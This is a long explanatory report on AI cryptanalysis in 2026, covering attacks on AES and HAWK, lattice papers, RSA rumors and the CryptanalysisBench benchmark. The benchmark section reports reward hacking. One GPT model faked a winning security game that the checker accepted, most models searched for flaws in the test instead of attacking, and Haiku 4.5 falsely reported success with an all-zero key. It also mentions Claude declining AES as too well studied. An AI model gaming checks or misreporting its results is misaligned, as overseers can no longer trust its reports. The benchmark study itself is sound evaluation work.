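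Aumasson also argues that nearly all attacks on symmetric ciphers are forms of differential cryptanalysis, which traces how a difference between two inputs affects the outputs. Since researchers have explored this area thoroughly, he considers entirely new classes of attack unlikely. Claude's AES attack fits this description because it refines a family of attacks that goes back to 2008. But Bao and colleagues' remark shows that researchers had left something unexamined in even the most-studied cipher, and in 2025 human researchers reduced the complexity of attacking seven-round ChaCha by a huge factor. Aumasson's argument is a good reason not to expect a sudden break of full AES, but it doesn't help much in predicting how quickly reduced-round records will fall.

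The weakest reason is that cryptanalysis is partly empirical. Analysts often find statistical patterns by experiment without fully understanding them, and Aumasson thinks having to design, run and interpret experiments makes the work harder for a language model. But by July 2026 Claude was already running experiments for days at a time, and Meta's models later wrote and tested their own code. Patterns too faint to measure are still a problem for both models and people.

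His best reason is that experts have spent thousands of hours attacking the established designs, mostly without success. This also fits MiniMax's results, which include collisions in seconds or less for the full versions of Waterfall-256 and Blender-256, two entries in the competition that produced SHA-3. No one had broken Blender-256's full-round collision resistance since its submission, but for years few people have had any reason to study a losing entry. In its first reports, Claude declined to try for the same reason, saying that AES was too well studied to attack. It was wrong about seven rounds, where a modest gain was still available, but nothing so far suggests that the same is true of ten.

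### After the warning about a plateau

In July, Anthropic warned against assuming that the models' abilities would level off, and asked how researchers should respond if a model found weaknesses that immediately affected real systems. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described the weaknesses as mathematical and said they were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

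*Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the US government of much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, but it isn't clear whether all of them did.

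The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, but the recommended remedy is the new quantum-resistant standards, which replace public-key schemes and leave AES in place. The weaknesses are therefore probably in public-key cryptography, where Green expected AI to make progress. Aumasson's prediction about "any of the established cryptographic schemes" now looks too broad, though his narrower argument about symmetric ciphers still holds. Anthropic's warning about later models has also held up, and anyone who had judged the future of AI cryptanalysis only by the small gain on AES would have been surprised. Because the companies are withholding their methods, outsiders can't tell whether anything Claude learned from weakened ciphers contributed to the new findings.

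## HAWK and the November 2026 lattice result: when size changes the meaning

In July 2026, alongside the AES attack, Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Claude had run it only on the smallest version, but the designers withdrew the entire scheme within a day. In November, Anthropic published a method that would overtake the best known attacks on the mathematics behind two encryption standards if the keys were large enough. The experts who reviewed it advised people to keep adopting those standards. The reactions differed because only the first attack weakens keys of the size people planned to use.

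### Signatures, lattices and NIST's contest

A digital signature shows that a message came from a particular sender and that nobody has changed it since. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature, a long number that depends on the message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Browsers use signatures to confirm that they have reached the right website. Anyone who recovers the private key can sign any message in the owner's name.

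A large quantum computer could break most of the signature schemes now in use. In 2022 NIST asked for additional schemes that would resist such a computer. It chooses among them through a contest in which anyone may attack the candidates. HAWK, one of these, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third.

HAWK's security depends on a lattice problem. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but usually in hundreds of dimensions. A set of arrows describes the grid if you can reach every point by adding and subtracting them. On graph paper, the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) do this, and so do (34, 55) and (21, 34). The second pair is harder to use because its arrows are long and point in almost the same direction. A computer can easily find the short arrows from the long ones in two dimensions, but the work grows exponentially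 with the number of dimensions. Many lattice schemes publish something like the long arrows and keep the short ones secret. In HAWK, the public key describes a disguised copy of a simple grid, and the private key records how to undo the disguise.

### The attack on the smallest HAWK

Researchers had already proved that an attack on HAWK would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in its lattice, meaning a way to move the grid so that it lands exactly on itself. They didn't know whether anyone could. Anthropic reports that Claude found such a symmetry and had a working, tested attack after about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One of its agents rejected the key idea as infeasible before a second found a way to exploit it. The person supervising the agents knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised them on keeping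 track of ideas and choosing software for the checks.

HAWK comes in three sizes, 256, 512 and 1,024. The designers meant the smallest only as a challenge for attackers. Recovering a HAWK-256 key should have taken about 2^64 steps, and Claude's attack does it in about 2^38. At a billion steps a second, that would cut the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. Anthropic published code that runs the attack to completion.

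### From 256 to 512

Nobody has a formula for calculating how much computation it would take to attack all ten rounds of AES from how much it takes to attack seven. The versions of HAWK, by contrast, share the same design and differ in lattice size. The symmetry comes from the kind of lattice HAWK uses, so it isn't a result of the small version's size.

The amount of computation an attack needs at each size is also fairly predictable. The usual attacks on lattice schemes handle a block of dimensions at a time, and a larger key requires larger blocks. Researchers have measured how the work grows with block size, so they can estimate the work for attacks that no one could run. HAWK's designers confirmed that Claude's attack roughly halves the block size an attacker needs. With that figure, cryptographers could calculate how much the attack weakens the larger versions.

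| Version | Estimated steps before | Estimated steps after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512, firmer estimate | 2^128 | At most 2^108 | At least a million times |
| HAWK-512, speculative estimate | 2^128 | 2^81 | 140 trillion times |

Cryptographers would say that HAWK-512 went from 128 bits of security to at most 108, and perhaps 81. The gap between the estimates shows that even a good formula needs assumptions at sizes where nobody can test it. The decision about HAWK didn't depend on which estimate was right, because even 108 bits misses the target by a factor of a million, and 81 bits would be next to "broken" on the scale that Aumasson proposed for ciphers.

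Unlike SIKE, HAWK could have recovered its security with larger keys. According to Anthropic, the keys would have to double in size, which would remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK over its competitors. Anthropic sent the attack to the designers in June, so they had weeks to check it before the public announcement. They withdrew HAWK from the contest 17 hours after the announcement, according to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum. Nobody had to change any software, because HAWK was still a candidate.

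The run on HAWK-256 was therefore strong evidence about the full problem, although nobody has recovered a HAWK-512 key. If the symmetry or the cost calculation had been wrong, the program would almost certainly have failed or taken far longer than 2^38 steps, so the only remaining doubt was about the extrapolation to the full problem.

### Four papers about lattices

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography that an unreleased research version of Claude had produced. One gives a quantum algorithm, a method that only a quantum computer could run, for problems underlying the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key over a connection that others can read, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. NIST chose both to replace schemes that a quantum computer would break.

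Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Signal and iMessage also use it.

Both standards use structured lattices, whose descriptions follow a repeating pattern. A program can store 256 numbers and generate the other 65,280 entries of a 256-by-256 table from them, whereas for an unstructured lattice it has to store the whole table. Structure makes keys smaller and software faster, but it might also give an attacker something to exploit. Features like this led Green to expect more from AI on public-key schemes than on ciphers like AES.

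Until November, the defense of structured lattices was that no one had found a good way to exploit their structure. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted the official security analysis of Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, as saying that the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice." The blog criticized the debate about structure for covering only one part of what an attacker might target.

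Anthropic's algorithm does use the structure. Ryan explains that it makes a structured lattice easier to break than an unstructured one of similar size, but only when the degree (the size of each repeating piece) is extremely large. In both standards the degree is only 256. The new method therefore has an advantage only on keys much larger than the real ones, whereas weakened versions of a problem are usually smaller than the real thing.

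The other three papers, which received less attention, strengthen the theoretical case for schemes that use unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported finding no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones.

### What an asymptotic result leaves out

The new algorithm is an asymptotic improvement, which means it is faster than earlier ones once the problem is large enough. Computer scientists classify algorithms by how the work grows with the problem's size, n. If the work is n^3, doubling n multiplies it by eight. This is polynomial growth, which is far slower than exponential growth such as 2^n. Anthropic's algorithm is quasi-polynomial, which is between the two but much closer to polynomial. When the number of repeating pieces stays fixed, its running time is n^O(log n), so the exponent rises slowly as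 n grows.

The O in that expression stands for an unstated constant. The table uses three invented methods to show why the constant matters (logarithms are base 2).

| n | Old method: 2^(n/2) | New method: n^(16 log n) | Improved method: n^(log n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1024 | 2^64 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1600 | 2^100 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2304 | 2^144 |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | 2^2704 | 2^169 |

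The new method becomes faster than the old one at a size between 4,096 and 8,192, but both are far too slow to be practical there, so an attacker gains nothing. The improved method would be a disaster for anyone using keys of size 256. Yet the new and improved methods both have running time n^O(log n), because this notation omits the constant in the exponent, which is 16 for the new method and 1 for the improved one.

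To find out what an asymptotic result means for real keys, someone has to work out the hidden constants and put in the real size. A new panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), did this with help from AI models. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The older attacks are also impossible to carry out, but they take vastly less work. CIRG called the scale "galactic", a word computer scientists use for algorithms that are faster in theory but need too much computation to use.

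The advantage also depends on which part of the key grows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and reach higher security levels by using more pieces, but the asymptotic speed-up comes from raising the degree. Anthropic's attack needs more computation when there are more pieces, so a bigger ML-KEM key isn't any closer to the range where the attack has an advantage.

Asymptotically, the HAWK attack was a smaller advance than the November algorithm, because breaking HAWK still took exponential time. It ended HAWK's candidacy because it cut the exponent by a large fraction at every size, including the sizes people meant to use. The November algorithm changed the type of growth, which a theorist would find much more exciting, but it didn't make any key now in use easier to break.

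### The rumor that AI had broken RSA

Before the papers came out, many people believed that AI had done something far more dangerous. Posts on social media in November claimed that an AI company had found a fast way to factor the large numbers used in RSA, an older public-key scheme that still secures many online systems. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key.

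Several real events made the rumor easier to believe. Scientific American reported that Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, had factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026), an Anthropic engineer factored a 270-digit number with Claude's help by coordinating computing capacity better, without a new algorithm. Both results were for a weakened version of RSA, since keys in common use have 617 digits.

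Google Research then published six AI-generated papers that some readers took for the breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) cites Charles Guillemet of Ledger, a company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency. He explained that the papers only proved, without the usual unproven assumptions, how long an existing factoring method takes. They gave no reason to change the recommended key lengths.

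The best-known person to take the rumors seriously was Scott Aaronson. In late November, he wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" relevant to codebreaking. He trusted his sources but had not seen the work. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) quotes his prediction that some of the algorithms would break systems in current use. As others repeated this, it became a claim about factoring. *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (America 2.0, 2026), a page that tracked the evidence, records his November 27 clarification that the result he had specific information about "will not lead to imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems."

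Aaronson had reasons beyond his sources. On November 23, three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of the VP≠VNP conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explained that the conjecture is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question and that researchers had treated it as a warm-up for that question since the late 1970s. If AI could settle such problems, a breakthrough in codebreaking was no longer far-fetched. Looking back a week later, Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote that he couldn't entirely dismiss the more alarming rumors when decades of mathematics were happening in weeks, but couldn't trace them to a source.

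This was a sensible way to combine the evidence. The recent proofs raised the prior odds that an AI company had found something important. The rumor about RSA added little evidence, because frightened people would have repeated it whether or not it was true. Aaronson's first post was still easy to misread because it put a well-sourced claim about unpublished results next to a prediction about deployed systems, and few readers distinguished the two.

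By then, even ordinary events looked suspicious. Steve Weis, a software engineer at Anthropic, shared CIRG's website on social media because he liked the group's aims. According to Wheatley (2026, *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*), this added to the speculation, and Weis had to explain that the group was independent and he wasn't hinting at anything. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptographer who knew about the lattice paper, posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible titles until one matched the hash.

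Nobody has published a fast factoring method or broken a full-size key, so the rumor about RSA was wrong, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. The broader suspicion was partly right. On December 2, the NSA urged a faster move to quantum-resistant cryptography. According to Zvi, the findings behind that warning were separate from the lattice papers. They are the weaknesses OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged on December 5. Alspach (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* that the two companies say these weaknesses do not affect the quantum-resistant standards.

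### No threat now, less confidence later

CIRG has 21 members from universities and industry, including Dan Boneh of Stanford, Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT and Matthew Green. Anthropic sent several of them drafts of the papers on November 16. On the day of publication, the group recommended continuing the move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Staying with RSA and similar schemes would be worse, because a quantum computer could break them with far fewer operations than the new attack needs.

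Ryan, who writes for the security company Trail of Bits, advised organizations that already use the standards to do nothing for now. He thought they were more likely to expose data through a mistake made while changing keys in a hurry than by waiting. The NSA also kept urging agencies to adopt quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that the NSA's advisory came two days after Anthropic's papers and that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are central to the encryption suite it wants agencies to adopt.

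Aaronson gave three reasons for seeing no imminent danger. The attack needs a quantum computer that doesn't exist, the hidden constants are huge, and systems that use these lattice schemes usually combine them with something else. The third reason adds little to the first, because the other scheme is usually an older algorithm that a quantum computer powerful enough for the lattice attack could also break. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, which would help if both were quantum-resistant.

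Aaronson was much less reassuring about the long term. He wrote that the structured problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, and that people very often improve the constants in an algorithm. He remembered asking why NIST didn't accept larger keys in return for a less structured problem when it settled on these designs in 2022, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

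Anthropic took a milder view, saying it was somewhat less confident in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run but still counted them among the strongest public-key algorithms available (Otto, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, 2026). Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) reports that the company saw the result as a limited signal that someone might find real weaknesses in future.

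These judgments are compatible because they are about different dates. The present version of the attack is impractical because it would take an estimated 2^1000 operations or more. We can infer little from this about later versions, and CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon. The group considers it an open question whether those improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards themselves.

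An algorithm that is impractical at first may or may not lead to a practical one. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that a polynomial-time method could solve linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of constraints. His method was too slow to be useful, but in 1984 Narendra Karmarkar introduced a different polynomial-time method that led to practical software. By contrast, the asymptotically fastest methods for multiplying matrices have been useless at any realistic size for decades, despite repeated improvements.

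So the paper should raise our estimate of the odds of a practical quantum attack on ML-KEM in the coming decades. Researchers would quite likely find an impractical attack first if a practical one is possible, and though they could still find an impractical one otherwise, it would be more surprising. The likelihood ratio is therefore above 1, though two examples from other fields can't show how far above. CIRG's statement mentions another sign of trouble, a recent attack on structured lattices that builds on a theoretical result from OpenAI. That attack runs on ordinary computers and is asymptotically a little faster than exponential.

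A small change in the long-term odds can matter today because some data must stay secret for a long time. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. Equipment with built-in cryptography may also stay in service for decades. CIRG therefore advises designers to make schemes easy to replace and to choose the highest security level each application can support. It also wants NIST to standardize alternatives with different designs, even if they are less efficient. NIST has already picked HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM.

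CIRG's last request was for the AI companies to share with cryptographers their findings, their failed attempts, the systems that withstood attack and the effort spent on each one. The group itself treated Anthropic's lack of success against unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure.

How much weight to give a search that finds nothing depends on how thorough it was. Suppose an expert thinks a scheme has a 20% chance of having a serious flaw, and an AI system then searches and finds nothing. If the search had a 90% chance of finding any such flaw, the expert's estimate should fall to about 2%. If it had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall to about 18%. When a company reports only that it found nothing, outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

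## CryptanalysisBench: the same schemes tested weakened and at full strength

CIRG wanted AI companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. A benchmark does this because every model gets the same list of targets and its failures are counted. In July 2026, alongside the attacks on HAWK and AES, Anthropic introduced CryptanalysisBench, which it built with academic partners. Fluri and colleagues tested models on most of its unbroken schemes, both in three weakened versions and at full strength, so we can compare how the same models did on each.

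### 191 targets and an automatic check

Each of the 191 tasks covers one scheme. NIST's competitions supplied 183 of the schemes: 15 block ciphers from the AES contest, 50 hash functions from the SHA-3 contest, 55 schemes for small devices and 63 quantum-resistant public-key schemes. The other eight include ChaCha and AIMer, a Korean signature scheme.

For 49 schemes, someone had already published a practical attack. The researchers knew of no practical attack on the other 142, except for four whose known attacks were too slow for the test. Some of the 142, such as AES, have survived decades of study. Others lost their competition early and got little attention afterwards, so Fluri and colleagues thought it plausible that practical attacks on them existed but nobody had looked for them.

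A model gets the scheme's source code and two hours on an eight-core machine to write a program that wins a "security game", for example by recovering a secret key, forging a message or finding a collision. A separate program holds the secrets and answers only the questions that the game allows. When time is up, the benchmark reruns the attack on fresh secrets. In games with a yes-or-no answer, the attack must win at least 17 games out of 20, which random guessing would do about 0.1% of the time.

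This benchmark had loopholes, like the coding benchmarks discussed later. In an early version, a GPT model set up a fake copy of the game that reported a win, and the checker accepted the win.

CryptanalysisBench tells the model, "It is possible to break this algorithm", and to keep going if it fails. For most of the 142 schemes, nobody knows whether that statement is true, and for full AES it is almost certainly false. Claude's early refusals to work on AES show why the researchers might want such a line. Even so, most models usually concluded that the full-strength schemes were secure and spent their remaining time looking for flaws in the test. GPT-5.5 did this most persistently. Claude Opus 4.8 instead tried a real attack and admitted that it had failed.

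### Why shrinking a scheme is unreliable

CryptanalysisBench weakened AES and ChaCha in the way cryptanalysts usually do, by removing rounds. It left four, five or six rounds for AES and two, four or six for ChaCha. Most of the other schemes had no customary way to weaken them, so Claude Opus 4.8 read the specifications and proposed three variants for each: an easy one meant to take 2^30 to 2^40 steps to break, a medium one meant to take 2^40 to 2^60, and a hard one meant to take 2^60 to 2^80.

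A scheme's security can collapse suddenly below some size, and an attack on the small version may not work on the original. Fluri and colleagues add that a scheme often has several settings that depend on each other, such as key size, block size and number of rounds, and it may be unclear which to change. They also note that it is hard to confirm that a variant has the intended strength, because that would require knowing the best attack on it.

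The hard variants were supposed to take at least 2^60 steps to break. At a billion steps a second on each core, the test machine could do about 2^46 steps in two hours, which is 20,000 times too few. If a model breaks a hard variant anyway, either it has found a better attack than the estimate assumed or the variant was weaker than intended. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these.

### Success rates before sorting

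The researchers ran every task twice and counted a scheme as broken if either run succeeded. They left out GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the work.

| Model | Easy variants | Medium variants | Hard variants | Full strength | Schemes with known practical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 73.5% |
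| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% | 85.7% |

Mythos 5's success rate on full-strength schemes is a quarter of its rate on easy variants, so a forecaster might expect, as a rule of thumb, that one in four successes on easy variants will carry over to full strength. GPT-5.5's results look even more promising, because its rate hardly drops between the hard variants and the full schemes. If these figures measured skill at breaking designs, restoring a scheme to its real size would barely make it safer.

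### Four kinds of win

The figures don't measure that, because many of the winning programs exploited something other than a scheme's design. Fluri and colleagues sorted the wins into four kinds. Together, the five models defeated 14 different schemes at full strength.

| Kind of win | Where the fault lies | Schemes broken at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Design flaw | In the scheme itself | 2: SpoC and KINDI |
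| Underspecified design | The specification leaves out a rule that security depends on | 2: LIMA and DAGS |
| Implementation bug | The published code contradicts a clear specification | 10: Blender, COMET, Ding, EMBLEM, HiMQ-3, LAKE, LOCKER, pqNTRUSign, Ramstake and Twister |
| Scaling artifact | In the change that made the scheme smaller | None, since nobody had shrunk these |

The clearest success is against SpoC, a scheme for encrypting and authenticating messages on small devices. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found a way to recover the full 128-bit key after requesting only two encryptions. Earlier published attacks either worked only on versions with fewer steps or needed a great deal of data to attack a smaller variant. As far as the researchers know, nobody had reported the flaw before.

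The designers of KINDI, a quantum-resistant scheme, left out a standard safeguard to save computing time and published a proof that they didn't need it. The proof contained an error, and Mythos 5 recovered the secret key.

LIMA and DAGS have flaws in the algorithms themselves, which affect every user, even when the code follows the specification faithfully. The ten implementation bugs are mistakes in the published code, and can be removed by correcting it to match the specification. For example, EMBLEM's code fills part of the public key with zeros. Such bugs can still be serious when people use the code. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview had earlier found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, and these too were programmers' mistakes.

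Eight or nine of each model's wins, mostly on easy variants, were scaling artifacts. For example, the shrunken version of the hash function Twister did not use some words in a message, so changing them left the fingerprint the same. The original Twister doesn't have this fault, although its published code has a different one.

Other researchers sort AI findings in a similar way. In the August study that found failures in eight published constructions, Naskrecki had AI agents submit evidence. A human researcher then decided whether it showed a break, a defect or a gap in what the scheme's guarantee covered.

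### The same results after sorting

The next table converts the percentages into numbers of schemes and compares all wins with those Fluri and colleagues considered genuine cryptanalysis. At full strength, it counts only design flaws. Each size had about 140 schemes.

| Model | Easy: all wins | Easy: genuine | Hard: all wins | Hard: genuine | Full: all wins | Full: design flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
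| GLM-5.2 | 20 | 13 | 12 | About 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 | 21 | 10 | About 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 17 | 11 | About 1 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 16 | 12 | About 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50 | 38 | 24 | About 8 | 12 | 2 |

Mythos 5's success rate now falls from 27% on easy variants to 1.5% at full strength, an 18-fold drop, compared with a fourfold drop in the raw figures. GPT-5.5's performance had seemed steady, with 12 wins on hard variants and ten at full strength, but only about one of the 12 was genuine, and none of the ten came from a design flaw.

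The raw rates looked flat because a bug in the code usually produces a win at every key size, so bugs add roughly the same number of wins to each column. Genuine attacks become rarer as the scheme gets stronger, so bugs account for most of the wins in the full-strength column.

Sorting the wins also changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 beat Sonnet 5 on easy variants by 27 to 24, but Sonnet 5 had one more genuine attack. On hard variants, Mythos 5 had about twice as many wins as any other model and about eight times as many genuine ones. The raw scores therefore made the models seem closer to breaking real designs than they were, and made Mythos 5's lead seem smaller than it was.

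Even the genuine wins on weakened versions are poor evidence about the full schemes. Most applied textbook methods to a small key or a low number of rounds, and Fluri and colleagues don't expect those attacks to work on the full schemes. The low success rate at full strength is also hard to interpret, because some of these schemes may have no practical attack, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

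### Sixteen hours in place of two

Fluri and colleagues also let Mythos 5 work for eight times as long. It then broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks, up from 42. One of the five it added was SIKE, the quantum-resistant scheme that researchers broke in 2022. Mythos 5 took 8.9 hours to break it. Of the other 142 schemes, it broke at least one version of 75, up from 61.

With a few more hours, the model's success rate on the full-strength schemes rose from 8.9% to 15.6%, but it broke most of the nine additional schemes through implementation defects. If the breaks weren't sorted by cause, the increase would make the model look much closer to breaking real designs.

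The extra time mainly helped the model finish what it had started. With every version counted separately, it solved 57 tasks that it had failed before, and on about 49 of these it had already found the weakness in the shorter run. It had needed more time to find a workable method, complete a search, or write and debug the program. A two-hour score therefore partly measures how fast a model can turn an idea into working code.

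The longer run also failed 12 tasks that the shorter ones had solved, which the researchers attribute to chance. Small gaps between models could also be due to chance, such as GLM-5.2's lead of one scheme over Sonnet 5 on medium variants.

### Remembering an attack or finding one

A model that breaks a scheme that has a published attack may be recalling the paper. The researchers forbade models to look up their targets and found no such searches in the logs, but a model doesn't need to search for something it learned in training. The researchers also told models to work from first principles, which may have made recall harder to spot. On one scheme, Mythos 5 wrote that attacks were known but that it had to derive its own.

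CryptanalysisBench tested how much recall matters by giving three Claude models a description of the published attack. Opus 4.8 improved from 36 wins to 45, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40 and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. If Mythos 5's main difficulty had been not knowing the attack, it should have won nearly all seven of the tasks it had lost, but it gained only two. The models never opened the description on close to half of the tasks they solved. Sonnet 5 did worse on one task with the description because it followed a slow published attack and ran out of time, although it had previously found a forgery that took seconds.

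AIMer was a cleaner test because the efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after all the models' training data ended. The attack assumes that the user mistakenly combines one secret with many different public values. The fewer values the attacker sees, the harder it is to recover the secret. The paper gives a simple method that needs about 109 values and a much better one that works with as few as 11.

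Fluri and colleagues tested six models with about 256, 150, 25, 15 and 11 values. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 succeeded only with 256. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 succeeded with 150 and with 25. GLM-5.2 and Sonnet 5 never succeeded, and no model succeeded with 15 or 11.

None of the models used the paper's better method, even where it would have been the most efficient, which suggests they hadn't seen it. But the two models that succeeded with 25 values had improved on the paper's simple method, reducing the number of values it needs to about 24. They could extend a familiar technique further than the experts had, but they didn't come up with the experts' main idea.

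Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 also failed with 256 values, which should have been the easiest level. Opus 4.7 abandoned an approach that worked for Opus 4.8 after recalling textbook estimates of how much computation the attack would take. A model that fails on a weakened version may still succeed on a harder one.

### From Haiku 4.5 to Mythos 5

On the 49 schemes with known practical attacks, Fluri and colleagues compared eight Claude models.

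| Model | Schemes broken, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 34 |
| Opus 4.7 | 34 |
| Opus 4.8 | 36 |
| Sonnet 5 | 37 |
| Mythos 5 | 42 |

Haiku 4.5 often reported success after submitting something that wasn't an attack, such as a key made entirely of zeros. Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly named the right attack but couldn't write a program to carry it out. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, broke 25 more schemes. Sonnet 4.5's score alone gave little reason to expect that jump, but its notes showed that it could already identify many of the right attacks.

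Stronger models also relied less on faulty code. Just over half of Sonnet 4.5's wins were genuine cryptanalysis, compared with about four-fifths of Mythos 5's.

The scores are less useful for comparing the best models. Mythos 5 broke only five more of these schemes than Sonnet 5 did, a gap of 14%, but on hard variants of the unbroken schemes it found about eight genuine attacks, while Sonnet 5 found one. When most models can solve most of a test, their scores no longer show how much they differ on harder problems.

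### MiniMax's results in November

Schneier, in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), called the July findings early results but "definitely something to watch." His post also attributes the HAWK and AES attacks to the benchmark, but they came from separate searches lasting days. On November 20, MiniMax reported that it had tested an unreleased model, which it calls MIM, on the benchmark schemes that have no known practical attacks, using what it describes as the same setup.

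Several schemes appear in both reports. The table compares MiniMax's results with the two-hour runs in July.

| Scheme | July | November | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall (hash function) | Mythos 5 broke weakened versions, including the hard one | Full-strength collisions in 0.045 seconds on one core | A break of a weakened version, then a break of the full design |
| Blender (hash function) | Full-strength break through a code bug | Full-round collisions in 0.36 to 2.3 seconds on one core | The design itself is now broken |
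| LOCKER (quantum-resistant scheme) | Full-strength break through a code bug | Shared secret recovered at every official size in 2 seconds | The design itself is now broken |
| LAKE (quantum-resistant scheme) | Full-strength break through a code bug | Working secret key in about 6 seconds for ROLLO-I-128, from the scheme that absorbed LAKE | A break of a related design |
| RQC (quantum-resistant scheme) | Genuine attack on a weakened version | Messages recovered at full strength through a code bug | No break of the full design |

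Waterfall is the only one of these schemes for which a genuine break of a weakened version was followed by a break of the full design. 高 (2026), in *国产模型扎进 AI4S 深水区，几毫秒破译尘封18年密码学悬案*, writes that researchers had already proposed a theoretical attack, but that nobody had been able to run one in the 18 years since the design was submitted. A different company's model broke the full version, possibly in a different way, so the sequence doesn't show that Mythos 5's method carried over.

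The results for Blender and LOCKER changed the most in meaning, but the list of schemes broken at full strength doesn't show this because both were already on it in July. MiniMax says that earlier models had exploited only a bug in Blender's code, while MIM found the bug and also broke the underlying construction. For LOCKER, MIM repaired the faulty code before attacking the mathematics, so the faulty code can't explain this result as it did the win in July.

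The opposite error would be to match names across the two reports and count RQC as a second Waterfall, because a weakened version was broken in July and the full scheme in November. The November result depends on a flaw in the published code, and MiniMax lists it separately, along with more than a dozen other bugs. One of these, a single mistyped operator in the signature scheme DRS, let MIM forge signatures in less than a second.

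The new attack on ROLLO isn't a repeat of the July task on LAKE, because LAKE and LOCKER both became part of ROLLO during NIST's competition. According to 高, the attack applies to the 2019 version of ROLLO-I-128.

### What four months changed

In July, five models found design flaws in two full-strength schemes. MiniMax's model later found flaws in at least three more: Waterfall, Blender and LOCKER. The 16-hour experiment had suggested that more time alone wouldn't be enough to find flaws in such schemes. That may still be true for Mythos 5, but the result was a poor guide to what another model could do by November.

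The July results on weakened versions were only a weak guide to which designs would be broken. Fluri and colleagues name six schemes whose hard variants Mythos 5 broke by genuine cryptanalysis: Arirang, Gravity-SPHINCS, NaSHA, Speck, Twofish and Waterfall. Of the three designs above, only Waterfall is on that list, so a forecaster who relied on the list alone would have missed the breaks of Blender and LOCKER.

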